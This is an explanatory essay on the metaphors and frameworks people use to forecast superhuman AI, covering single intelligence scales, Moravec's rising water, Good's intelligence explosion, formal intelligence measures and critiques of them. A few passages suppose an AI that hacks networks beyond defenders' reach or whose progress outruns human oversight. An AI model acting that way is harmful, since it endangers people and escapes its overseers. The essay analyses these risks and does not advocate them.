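# Metaphors and frameworks for the possible paths to superhuman machine intelligence

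## What these metaphors and frameworks are, and the terms they use

Superhuman machine intelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that outperforms people at most or all mental work. It has no precedent, so people who forecast how it might arrive tend to reason by comparison. They picture AI as water rising over a landscape, an explosion, an aircraft leaving the runway, or a point moving up a scale on which humans stand partway. These pictures are metaphors, which describe one thing in terms of another so that conclusions about the second are applied to the first. Some forecasters also build a framework, an organised set of concepts, sometimes with equations, for reasoning about how AI may develop. There is no sharp line between metaphors and frameworks, and many frameworks are still named after the metaphor they grew out of.

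The choice of metaphor or framework matters because the same fact can support very different forecasts. One such fact is that, by late 2026, AI systems help to build their own successors. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field for the research organisation RAND, gives an early public example. In February 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a programming model called GPT-5.3-Codex and described it as "our first model that was instrumental in creating itself".

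The roboticist Hans Moravec compared AI progress to rising water. Human skills are the land, with easy skills on low ground and hard ones on high ground. A forecaster using this metaphor looks at which skills are just above the water and estimates how fast it is rising. Programming is one more stretch of land, so flooding it should not change the rate. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good used the metaphor of an explosion. In this view, programming is a special case because it is part of the work that produces AI. A system that programs well speeds up the arrival of a better system, which programs better still, so progress accelerates.

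Both forecasters start from the same announcement. They disagree about how much such a model speeds up AI research and whether that gain grows or shrinks from one round to the next, neither of which the announcement covers.

### The basic terms

Capability is what an AI system can do, measured by its success at tasks. Somebody has to choose those tasks, and the choice affects both the measurement and any conclusions drawn from it.

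Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI about as capable as a typical person at most cognitive tasks. Other definitions are in use, and Sarma and colleagues list eight. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by performance on most economically valuable work. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues score AI systems against the standard of a well-educated adult in ten areas of human cognition, such as reasoning and memory. By their measure, GPT-4 reached 27 percent of AGI and GPT-5 reached 57 percent. Others define the target by its consequences, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth, and call it transformative AI.

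These differences can shift forecasts by decades. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2023, the median estimate was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The 69-year gap seems odd, since a machine that beats people at every task should be able to do every job. Sarma and colleagues attribute it in one place to the need to deploy the machines throughout the economy and in another to the wording of the question. Either way, a date for "AGI" means little unless the forecaster says which target it refers to.

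Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some authors also require it to outperform large groups of experts. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt defines a level between AGI and superintelligence, at which AI matches or exceeds the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task.

Recursive self-improvement, in the broad sense, is AI helping to develop better AI, which then helps more. In this sense it has begun. Sarma and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for systems that can automate all or nearly all of AI research and development, and they treat help with writing code or designing experiments as a limited early form. People who disagree about whether recursive self-improvement "is happening" may just be using the term in different senses.

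An intelligence explosion is a rapid, accelerating rise in capability driven by recursive self-improvement. Recursive self-improvement can occur without an explosion, because each round might yield less than the one before.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from about human level to far beyond it. The term doesn't imply a particular speed or cause. A takeoff could last thirty years, and human researchers with ever larger computers could in principle bring one about with little help from AI.

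These terms separate three questions that forecasters often confuse: how capable AI becomes, how fast it gets there, and how it affects the world. Sarma and colleagues show how easily the first and last are confused. They distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when productivity, jobs or security begin to change measurably. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 can then both be right. The delay between the stages is uncertain. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into sector-wide productivity gains, whereas ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months.

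Most metaphors address one of three questions (how capable AI can become, how fast it will improve, and what effects it will have) but also suggest answers to the others. A scale with humans partway up concerns how capable AI can become, not how fast. "Explosion" describes speed, but it also suggests destruction, which would need a separate argument. A fast "takeoff" need not lead to very high capability, just as an aircraft can take off quickly and level out at a modest height.

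### How a metaphor carries an argument

The standard account of metaphor in thought comes from *Metaphors We Live By* (1980), by the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson. They held that people understand abstract things largely through more concrete ones, and that figures of speech reflect this. Someone who talks about "digesting" information, for example, is treating ideas as food. The concrete thing is called the source, the abstract thing is called the target, and the mapping pairs parts of one with parts of the other.

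People draw conclusions from a metaphor by following those pairings. *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning* gives a clear political example, the European phrase "refugee flood". The phrase pairs people with water and a country with dry land. Listeners know that dams hold back floods, and the counterpart of a dam on the target side is a border fence, so they arrive at a policy without hearing a case for it. The metaphor also leaves out refugees' reasons for moving, since water has none, so a policy that dealt with those reasons has no counterpart in the flood.

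AI metaphors work the same way. In the picture of rising water, the water level stands for capability and the height of the ground for the difficulty of a skill. Still water has the same level everywhere, so a reader who takes the picture seriously will expect AI to master equally difficult skills at about the same time. That expectation may be false, because it comes from a fact about water and not from any measurement of AI. Even without figurative words, a chart with "intelligence" on the vertical axis and a horizontal line marked "human" brings in the picture of a scale, including the assumption that one number is enough to describe intelligence.

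Four questions bring arguments of this kind into the open, for loose metaphors and for frameworks with equations alike:

1. What is the quantity? Something rises, explodes or takes off, and it should be possible to say what it is and how one would measure it.
2. What makes it change? The cause might be more computing power, more researchers, or AI itself.
3. What does the picture predict? A forecast that fits every outcome is no use, so the prediction has to rule something out.
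4. Where does the mapping fail?

The fourth needs some care, because every mapping fails somewhere. A failure matters when the conclusion depends on the part that fails. Aircraft need runways and AI does not, but that difference doesn't make any forecast less accurate. If someone argues that AI progress will be hard to stop because an explosion is hard to stop, however, it matters a lot that AI research needs chips, electricity and staff, all of which people can withhold.

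### Whether metaphors change what people conclude

The best-known evidence that people are swayed by arguments hidden in metaphors comes from a study about crime. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in an invented city called Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city and half that it was a virus infecting it, but the statistics were identical. Of the beast group's usable answers about what the city should do, 74 percent favoured enforcement, such as more police and harsher sentences, compared with 56 percent in the virus group, where more people wanted to treat root causes like poverty. Only 3 percent of participants said the metaphor had influenced them, and most cited the statistics.

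A second experiment changed only one word, and the figures were 71 percent for "beast" and 54 percent for "virus". In one follow-up, people thought of a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a report without the metaphor. The difference vanished, so the word alone was not enough. In another, people chose what further information they wanted about the city. The metaphor had affected this choice when it came first in the report, but it had no effect when it came in the last sentence. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that a metaphor shapes how readers take in what comes after it. In a second series of experiments, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), they found the effect even among people who could no longer remember which metaphor they had read.

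*When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers, 2014) followed up the 2013 work and added a neutral version in which crime was simply a "problem". Without a neutral version, a difference between the groups could come from the beast metaphor, the virus metaphor or both. In four experiments, with 253, 259, 252 and 1,026 participants, people ranked five policies. The metaphor made no detectable difference in any of them. In the largest, on a scale from 0 to 2 where 2 is most in favour of enforcement, the averages were 1.05 for the beast, 1.09 for the virus and 1.10 for the plain problem. In the two experiments that asked for opinions beforehand, reading about crime made people more favourable to enforcement, whatever the wording.

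Thibodeau and Boroditsky, who ran the original study, replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015). One of the five policies was a neighbourhood watch programme, which people rated as leaning towards enforcement in 2011 but towards reform in 2014. When they counted it as reform, the effect returned in data pooled from the largest Steen experiment and a new one of their own: 34.0 percent chose enforcement after the beast metaphor and 29.6 percent after the virus metaphor. This is weak evidence, because the same pooled data showed an effect in the wrong direction under the old classification.

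Their other new experiment is better evidence because it dropped the ambiguous option and let people choose only between police patrols and education reform. Patrols were chosen by 61.0 percent of people who read the beast metaphor and 53.4 percent of those who read the virus metaphor. That gap of under 8 points is less than half the 2011 gap. In the same experiment, Republicans and Democrats differed by about 22 points. These results suggest that one metaphorical word can sometimes shift an opinion a little.

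In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected the public's metaphors for AI. Between May 2023 and August 2024 they asked Americans to complete the phrase "AI is like" and kept about 11,800 answers. The most common comparisons were with a tool and a brain, at 10 percent each, followed by a search engine at 9 percent. Comparisons with a god made up 1 percent, and with a thief 0.5 percent. Over the period, the share of metaphors that made AI human-like rose by 34 percent. People's metaphors also correlated with how much they trusted AI. A regression that included the metaphors, and the warmth, competence and human-likeness they implied, explained 21 percent of the variation in trust, while demographics and use of AI tools alone explained 12 percent. But trust could easily be shaping the metaphors, since people who already distrust AI would be more likely to compare it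 to a thief.

Almost all of these popular metaphors describe what AI is like now rather than a path it might take, as one would expect, since Cheng and colleagues asked for a metaphor for how AI works. The answers closest to a forecaster's metaphor, 2 percent of the total, compared AI to a plant or some other living thing that grows and may get out of control.

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) report an experiment with 815 people. Some read articles in which AI systems "think" and make decisions, while others read the same articles reworded to describe patterns and mechanisms. The researchers compared how the two groups' views had shifted on 13 measures, including who is to blame for harm and whether humans may lose control. The data favoured no difference on 12 measures and were inconclusive on the other. A separate group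 of 97 read articles warning of catastrophe, and afterwards they thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less faith in safety testing.

Hou and colleagues suggest that substance may matter more than style. That seems right but incomplete, because the warning articles also used metaphors. One passage compared AI to nuclear weapons and described a ticking clock. A comparison that supplies the content of an argument may well have more effect than a verb that makes AI sound human. None of these experiments tested professional AI forecasters or compared the metaphor of rising water with that of an explosion, so the case for examining such metaphors has to rest on the arguments they contain.

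### Where disputes about AI risk divide

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) took interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many AI researchers, and used several language models to break each guest's reasoning into premises. They then paired optimists with pessimists and looked for the root disagreements, the ones that would remain if everything else were settled.

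On existential risk, the danger that AI destroys humanity, 40.1 percent of root disagreements were about what causes what, 25.7 percent were about forecasts, 19.0 percent were about current facts, and 11.1 percent were about values. Current facts made up a larger share of the premises, 38.6 percent. A view about takeoff can be a forecast (how soon) or a causal belief (whether AI's progress outruns human oversight), so takeoff's share of the disagreements can't be calculated from these figures. But most of the root disagreements were about causes or forecasts, the kinds of questions that metaphors of progress cover. On jobs, forecasts made up nearly half of the root disagreements, and the central issue was an explicit comparison, whether AI resembles the earlier machines that destroyed many jobs and created more.

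Two of the guests, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but LeCun thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated, while Yampolskiy thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible. Koçak and colleagues trace this dispute to three underlying disagreements, one of which is whether capability will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace. Settling that one would also resolve four further disagreements between the two men.

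Both also argue by comparison. Yampolskiy likens permanently safe superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. LeCun expects personal AI assistants to block manipulation by other AIs much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. He also points to history, in which every breakthrough has met with countermeasures in a game of cat and mouse. Another of the three roots is whether that history applies here. It applies only if people survive the first serious failure and can build the countermeasure, and Yampolskiy answers that extinction allows no second chance.

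## Intelligence as a single scale

The simplest picture of AI progress is a line representing levels of intelligence, with insects and mice near one end and people some way along it. Machines start behind people, catch up and keep going. This picture assumes that any two minds can be compared by how much intelligence they have.

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom marked thresholds on this scale. A machine first reaches the human baseline, later the combined intellect of all humanity, and eventually "strong superintelligence", far beyond anything humanity could manage together. The thresholds are in order, but a forecast would also need the distances between them, which are not given. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) quote Bostrom's passage in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* before attacking the idea behind it.

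The best-known claim about distances on the scale of intelligence is from *My Childhood Role Model* (2008) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI. He wrote that in everyday life the scale seems to run from the village idiot to Einstein. He redrew it with a mouse, a chimp, the village idiot and Einstein near the left end and a long empty stretch to the right. He argued that Einstein's brain and the village idiot's differ only by minor adjustments, since both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, while a chimpanzee's brain differs much more in design. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at a conference in 2006 and objected that Einstein belonged far off to the right.

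Yudkowsky was counting differences in brain design, and Hofstadter was perhaps thinking of what people achieve. Small differences in design can produce large differences in achievement, so each could be right about his own scale.

In *Three Observations* (2025), Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it", chiefly computing power and data. By this rule, every tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence, so going from 1 to 10 units helps as much as going from 10 to 100.

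Together, these claims can be used to forecast how long AI will take to cross the range of human intelligence. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) estimates that effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the gain from more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. (Better hardware contributes a factor of 1.5, higher spending 2.5 and better algorithms 3, which multiply to 11.25.) If effective compute is the resource in Altman's rule, AI moves one step along the line each year. Nobody has measured the distance from the village idiot to Einstein in these steps. If it is two steps, people would have two years between the first AI that can do ordinary work and the first that no human expert can match. If it is ten, they would have a decade.

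The word "log" in Altman's rule is also a problem. A ranking shows which of two models is ahead but not by how much, and many different units fit the same ranking. If one researcher scores models by the logarithm of their resources and another by the resources themselves, both will put the models in the same order, but the first will report steady growth where the second reports exponential growth. Altman's rule can therefore only be true of a stated measure with stated units, and he gives neither. He also says that steady gains in intelligence have "super-exponential" value to society, so slow movement on his scale could still mean fast change in society.

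### How long machines took to cross the human range

AI Impacts (2020), a research group that studies the future of AI, examined how long machines took to get from the bottom to the top of the range of human performance in several tasks.

| Task | Range crossed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to superhuman | About 49 years |
| Go | Beginner to superhuman | Over 30 years |
| English draughts | Beginner to superhuman | Over 30 years |
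| StarCraft (a video game) | Beginner to high professional | About 20 years |
| ImageNet (labelling photographs) | Untrained to trained person | 3 years |

Chess has the best records because its Elo ratings use only game results to place every player on one scale. A 400-point lead means an expected score of about 91 percent. Beginners sit near 800, average players near 1,500 and professionals near 2,200, and the human record is 2,882. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) rates a 1957 program at about 800, though this figure comes from a graph by Hans Moravec with no stated source.

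In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Stafford's *Superhuman intelligence already exists* gives Kasparov's rating at the time as 2,795, and *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* gives 2,860. Winning one match doesn't establish a rating, but if Deep Blue played at about Kasparov's level, machines had gained roughly 2,000 points in 40 years, or 50 points a year. AI Impacts dates superhuman chess to 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2,902. By July 2020 the best engine was rated 3,558, a gain of about 47 points a year since 2006.

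Machines improved at a fairly steady pace through the human range and at about the same pace above it. At 50 points a year, going from average player to professional alone takes 14 years. These rates are rough because modern engines earn their ratings mostly against each other, but even a large error would not reduce half a century to a short period.

In chess and Go, programs took less time to reach the human range than to cross it. The first complete chess program already played like a human beginner. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) finds that Go programs took at most 19 years to reach beginner level and then more than 30 to become superhuman. Only image labelling fits the idea that machines cross the human range quickly, and the range there was narrower to begin with.

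Chess is an imperfect test of Yudkowsky's diagram, which concerns general intelligence. Mice don't play chess, and Elo ratings start roughly at the level of human beginners, so the ratings can't show how far a mouse is from a person. General systems might also cross the human range faster than programs that small teams wrote by hand for one game. Both points weaken the chess evidence, but neither is evidence that AI will cross that range quickly. A small difference between two human brains implies a quick crossing only if AI developers have a similarly small difference to make up, and brain anatomy doesn't show that they do.

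### A formal definition of the scale

If intelligence is one quantity, it should be possible to define it. The most ambitious attempt is *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. They started from an informal definition, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned each part of it into mathematics:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

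- π is the agent, a rule that chooses the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, which answers the agent's actions with observations and rewards. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, sees the result and wins money if it was right.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
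- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight the environment gets. Each extra bit halves it, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit one less than a millionth.
- Υ is the agent's universal intelligence, a single number.

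There are infinitely many environments, so Legg and Hutter could not weight them all equally. They gave more weight to simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. For example, people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. A more complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the next, but that answer would count as wrong on an intelligence test.

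The measure gives some sensible results. Deep Blue scores very low, because chess is one fairly complex environment with a small weight and it is useless in the others. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have worked would score higher, since it learns a little almost everywhere. But Legg and Hutter could not say where a person would score. The human brain is specialised for human senses, and they thought people might do no better than some learning algorithms. The human level on the formal scale is therefore unknown, although every forecast in this section depends on it.

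The top end of the scale is better understood. The agent with the highest possible score is called AIXI. It treats every computable environment as one it might be in, and initially considers simpler ones more probable. After each observation it updates those probabilities, then picks the action with the highest expected future reward across the remaining possibilities. Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can compute K in general. Finding the shortest program that produces a given output would require trying all the shorter ones, some of which run forever, and there is no sure way to tell in advance which ones will. The score Υ can't be computed for the same reason. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) calls it a purely theoretical definition, unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly.

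Algorithms that approximate AIXI exist, and they improve with more computing power. But Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, note that the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing computing power for steady gains in intelligence. This resembles Altman's logarithmic rule, although his rule concerns commercial models rather than theoretical algorithms.

The more damaging objection is about the weights. The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it, so K depends on the choice of reference computer. Legg and Hutter knew this and replied that switching computers adds at most a fixed number of bits, which should be small for reasonable machines. But the weights are powers of two, so even a shift of 20 bits changes a weight by a factor of about a million.

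Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how much an agent's score can depend on the choice of reference computer. They describe an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows some chosen policy, but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. With a suitably chosen reference computer, this environment gets most of the weight in the measure, so the chosen policy scores close to the maximum, however silly it is. AIXI can score close to the minimum if the measure uses a different reference computer from the one AIXI was designed around. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective". The reference computers in these proofs are contrived, and an agreed natural one would rule them out, but nobody has found one.

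Even with a sensible computer, the score across "all environments" depends almost entirely on performance in those with a complexity of 100 bits or less, according to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019). Almost all environments are more complex than that.

### Scales fitted to real systems

Practical measures start from benchmarks, fixed sets of test tasks that models have actually attempted. Comparing models from different years is awkward, because old models fail nearly everything on new benchmarks and new models get nearly everything right on old ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, gets round this with a method called benchmark stitching, which Ho and colleagues set out in 2025. The method gives each model one capability number, C, and gives each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, a, which describes how sharply scores rise as capability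 increases:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. With a slope of 1, a model two units above the difficulty should score 88 percent and a model two units below it 12 percent. A computer searches for the values of C, D and a that best reproduce all the known scores. The models don't all have to be tested on the same benchmarks. If an old and a middling model were both tested on an easy benchmark, and the middling model and a new one on a hard benchmark, the middling model's results allow the other two to be compared. The zero point and the size of a unit are conventions, as on a thermometer.

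The index gives each model one number because its formula allows only one. A model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at spatial puzzles gets a value in between, so the formula predicts too low a score in mathematics and too high a score on the puzzles. The size of these errors tests how well a single scale fits, and the Legg-Hutter measure has no comparable test. If the errors are small, one number summarises performance on these benchmarks well, but it may not summarise anything else. The choice of benchmarks also implicitly weights the index, so one built from ten mathematics tests and one test of common sense mostly measures mathematics.

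In their levels of AGI, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind rate a system's performance and breadth separately. An "emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person. A "competent" system is at least as good as the median skilled adult, an "expert" system reaches the 90th percentile of skilled adults, a "virtuoso" system reaches the 99th, and a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Each level has a narrow and a general version, so the framework can classify systems that are hard to place on a single scale, such as modern chess engines, which are superhuman but narrow, and the chatbots of 2023, which counted as general but only emerging.

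Using percentiles also puts people on the scale, which Legg and Hutter could not do. But percentiles stop at the best human, so they can't show how far beyond that a machine has gone. Genewein and colleagues define AGI as "competent" but set the bar for superintelligence above the top level. A superintelligence would have to beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. They don't think the exact thresholds matter much, because intelligence on the Legg-Hutter measure is a continuum. But they also say they don't use that measure literally, and since nobody can compute it, it is weak evidence that intelligence is a continuum in practice.

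### The case against one score

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), the technology writer Kevin Kelly called "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept. He compared the idea of intelligence as a single line to the old ladder of evolution, which placed fish below reptiles and reptiles below people. Biologists have abandoned the ladder because every living species has been evolving for the same length of time. Kelly argued that if intelligence were a single line, zoologists should be able to rank animals as different as an octopus, a parrot and a gorilla on it, but there is no evidence of such a ranking. A squirrel can remember where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is less intelligent than people in most other respects. He expected AI to produce many new kinds of thinking, each with its own strengths.

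Later evidence has weakened two of Kelly's supporting arguments. He argued that general minds must perform worse than specialised ones because engineers can't optimise everything at once. But language models trained on all kinds of text have since replaced systems that linguists designed for particular jobs. He also asked what evidence there is that humans aren't already at the maximum. In chess, at least, the best engine's rating is almost 700 points above the human record.

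His point about speed holds up better. Kelly asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil for evidence that AI's intelligence was growing exponentially. Kurzweil answered that each new level takes exponentially more computation and complexity, so the levels themselves arrive at a steady rate. This is Altman's logarithm again, eight years earlier, and Kelly was right that it describes growing effort more than growing output. (Whether AI that does AI research can escape that cost is a matter for the growth equations of the intelligence explosion.)

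Chilson and Schwitzgebel give the more careful version of this criticism. They define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, as the use of information to achieve goals in environments, but deny that it can be reduced to a single score. To get one, you would have to divide thinking into types of task, measure a system on each and decide how much each type counts. They argue that there is no correct way to divide or weight the tasks, and that for any scheme that gives a system a score of 3.56, some equally plausible scheme gives a very different one.

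Which of two systems ranks higher can depend on how the tasks are weighted. Suppose system X scores 90 on one task and 40 on another, and system Y scores 60 on both. If the first task has a weight of 0.7 and the second 0.3, X leads by 75 to 60. If the weights are reversed, Y leads by 60 to 55. The order changes when the first task's weight passes 0.4, and no fact about X or Y determines which side of 0.4 is right. Somebody who thinks that a mind is only as good as its weakest ability would compare the lowest scores instead and put Y first by 60 to 40. Leike and Hutter's result relies on the same effect with infinitely many tasks, since changing the reference computer changes the weights.

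Using people as the standard doesn't settle the weights either. Humans pick up language easily but have a tiny working memory, do arithmetic slowly and would achieve almost nothing in the deep sea. A test built around what people do well will favour people. Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe AI as "strange intelligence", superhuman at some tasks and poor at others in a pattern no person shows. They think the linear picture misleads both AI's critics and its admirers. If intelligence were one quantity, a program that mistook a strawberry for a toy poodle would have to be far below us, yet nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence because they fall for optical illusions. A program with a high IQ score would also have to be good at most things.

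### The replies

Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, answered Kelly in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*. He was willing to accept that intelligence has many dimensions, but not that this makes "smarter than humans" meaningless. Playing center field in baseball takes running, throwing, judging pitches and hitting. Every major-league center fielder is better than Felten at all of these, and so is the better player however the skills are weighted. In the example above, a system Z that scored 95 and 65 would likewise beat both X and Y under any weights.

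This refutes Kelly's claim as he stated it, but being better at everything is a very demanding standard for "smarter" in general. One of Felten's readers pointed out that the skills of a center fielder are well known, whereas nobody has a complete list of the skills that make up intelligence. The longer the list, the less likely it is that any mind is best at every skill on it. Humans are no better than squirrels at finding acorns, yet few people would hesitate to call humans more intelligent.

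In *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander responded to a critic who claimed that arguments for an intelligence explosion treat intelligence as a mystical essence. Alexander compared intelligence to strength. Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother, so he would beat her at weightlifting, boxing, wrestling and almost any other test of strength. The word "stronger" is useful because people who do well on one of these tests tend to do well on the others. It stops being useful for close cases like Tyson and Arnold Schwarzenegger, who might each win some tests. Similarly, there may be no answer to whether Einstein was smarter than Beethoven.

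Mental abilities tend to go together in people. Alexander gives a correlation of 0.72 between verbal and mathematical scores on the SAT, an American university entrance test, which is close to the 0.76 correlation between the grip strengths of a person's two hands. A correlation of 0.72 means that one score accounts for about half of the variation in the other (0.72² ≈ 0.52). He sees the same pattern in AI, where GPT-4 beats GPT-2 at both parts of the SAT, and he attributes it to common causes, since bigger networks with more training data get better at many things at once.

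That is a good reason to speak of more and less intelligent people, and of more and less intelligent models, but a weaker reason to put people and models on the same scale. The correlation among humans reflects a shared brain design and schooling, while the correlation among models reflects shared methods and growing budgets. Neither correlation implies that a model with a person's score in mathematics will have that person's common sense. *Contra Alexander on the Bitter Lesson and IQ* accepts that computing power and data may play the role in AI that general intelligence plays in people, but argues that AI models combine several distinct functions, which have to be examined separately.

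*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) attributes much of this dispute to assumptions people held before looking at the evidence. Intelligence realists believe in a single universal capacity that science can discover and use to rank very different systems, while pluralists believe in many capacities that make sense only in their own settings. When AI performance rises smoothly with scale, realists see machines converging on general intelligence, and pluralists see models getting better at the particular benchmarks their makers optimise. When a model fails, realists blame a shortage of data or engineering, whereas pluralists see a basic mismatch.

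Oldenburg and colleagues use the example of a desert ant to show why it is hard to persuade either side. The ant finds its way home by keeping track of the distance and direction it has travelled, which works in an empty desert but would fail in a forest. Pluralists conclude that there is no best method of navigation. Realists reply that ants and people solve the same abstract problem, planning a path under uncertainty, in different ways. Pluralists then deny that the ant has that problem at all, because "path planning" is a human description of its behaviour. No further fact about ants would settle this disagreement. But Oldenburg and colleagues also point out a problem with pluralism. If every way of coping with an environment counts as intelligence, then every surviving species is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything.

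### Forecasts that need the scale and forecasts that don't

Very little of the worry about powerful AI depends on the realist view that intelligence is a single thing. Alexander imagines a box of steroids with a very tight lid. Anyone strong enough to open it can become stronger, whether or not strength is a single thing, because only the grip needed for the lid matters. In AI, the corresponding ability is designing chips and better AI systems. A machine that does this very well could speed up its own improvement even if it is bad at folding laundry. Similarly, an AI that breaks into computer networks better than any defender can protect them is a threat however poorly it does at other tasks.

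Superintelligence also makes sense without a single scale if it means being better at nearly everything. A forecaster then has to give some reason to expect a long list of separate achievements. Altman's logarithm can be kept too if he names the measure, because people can check whether a given index rises by so many points for each tenfold increase in computing power.

The idea of a single moment when AI reaches human level is harder to defend. Felten expected machines to overtake people gradually, in one dimension after another. The philosopher Susan Schneider, whose work Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on, warns that AI may never pass through a stage at which it resembles an ordinary person. It would have to pass through a human level only if intelligence were a single scale. Otherwise, people waiting for a recognisably human machine as their warning could still be waiting long after AI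 has become superhuman at the things that matter most.

Yudkowsky's claim that the gap between the village idiot and Einstein is short also depends on measuring intelligence on a single scale. Without that scale, each task has its own gap, and AI took from three years to almost fifty to cross the ones in AI Impacts' records.

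## Rising water over a landscape of human skills

Hans Moravec's metaphor represents machine ability as a single rising water level and human skills as a landscape. Each skill has its own height, rather than all human ability sitting at one point on a scale, so machines can overtake people at chess decades before they overtake them at football. The metaphor appears near the end of *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), an article mostly about the speed and price of computers.

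Moravec compared the growing performance of computers to water rising over a "landscape of human competence". Arithmetic and rote memorisation are lowlands, chess and theorem proving are foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction are mountain peaks. The water began to cover the lowlands around 1950, displacing human calculators and record clerks, and had reached the foothills by 1998. At that rate, Moravec expected it to cover the peaks by about 2048.

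A skill's height in this landscape is the computing power a machine needs to match people at it. Catching a ball is higher than long division, even though most people find long division harder, because people are so good at catching that a machine needs far more computing power to match them. Moravec gave enough figures to estimate these heights roughly in MIPS (millions of computer instructions per second). He started from the retina, which detects about a million edges and movements ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so a computer would need 1,000 MIPS to match the retina. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching everything a person can do would take 100 million MIPS.

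| Human ability | Computing power needed to match it (MIPS) |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Less than 0.000001 |
| Detecting edges and movement, as the retina does | 1,000 |
| Chess at Kasparov's level | About 3 million |
| Everything the brain does | 100 million |

The chess figure is the speed an ordinary computer would have needed to do the work of Deep Blue's special chips. Moravec thought it supported his estimate for the brain, since Kasparov could plausibly apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, so the support is weak.

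The physicist Max Tegmark redrew the landscape in his book *Life 3.0* (2017) and added a critical sea level, at which machines become able to design AI. People raise the water by improving machines until it reaches that level, after which machines can raise it themselves, perhaps much faster. The height of AI design therefore matters more than that of any other skill, whereas in Moravec's version nothing on land affects the water.

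AI design is really many skills, however, and they are not all at the same height. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how often the company's coding agents complete research tasks without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the estimate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs but 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models for users. The water could therefore cover AI design one part at a time, with people still doing the rest. (How much this already speeds up AI research is a separate question, about measurement.)

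### The picture as a model

Every task has a height h, the computing power a machine needs to match people at it. The water level L is the computing power that machines have. The water covers a task when L reaches h. A forecaster who knew all the heights and how fast L was rising could predict when machines would match people at each task.

In 1998 an individual AI program typically had about 500 MIPS to work with. Reaching 100 million MIPS takes between 17 and 18 doublings. If computers doubled in power every year, as they seemed to be doing in the late 1990s, they would get there around 2016. If each doubling took 18 months, as in the 1980s, they would get there around 2024. Moravec expected cheap machines with enough power in the 2020s. He expected the water to reach the peaks later, which leaves about two decades for people to work out the software.

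His best evidence that computing power matters so much came from the years between 1960 and 1990. Computers in general became about 100,000 times more powerful in that period, but AI researchers kept moving to cheaper machines and had only about 1 MIPS throughout. Most of the field made little progress, but chess programs improved steadily because the prestige of computer chess attracted sponsors with very large machines.

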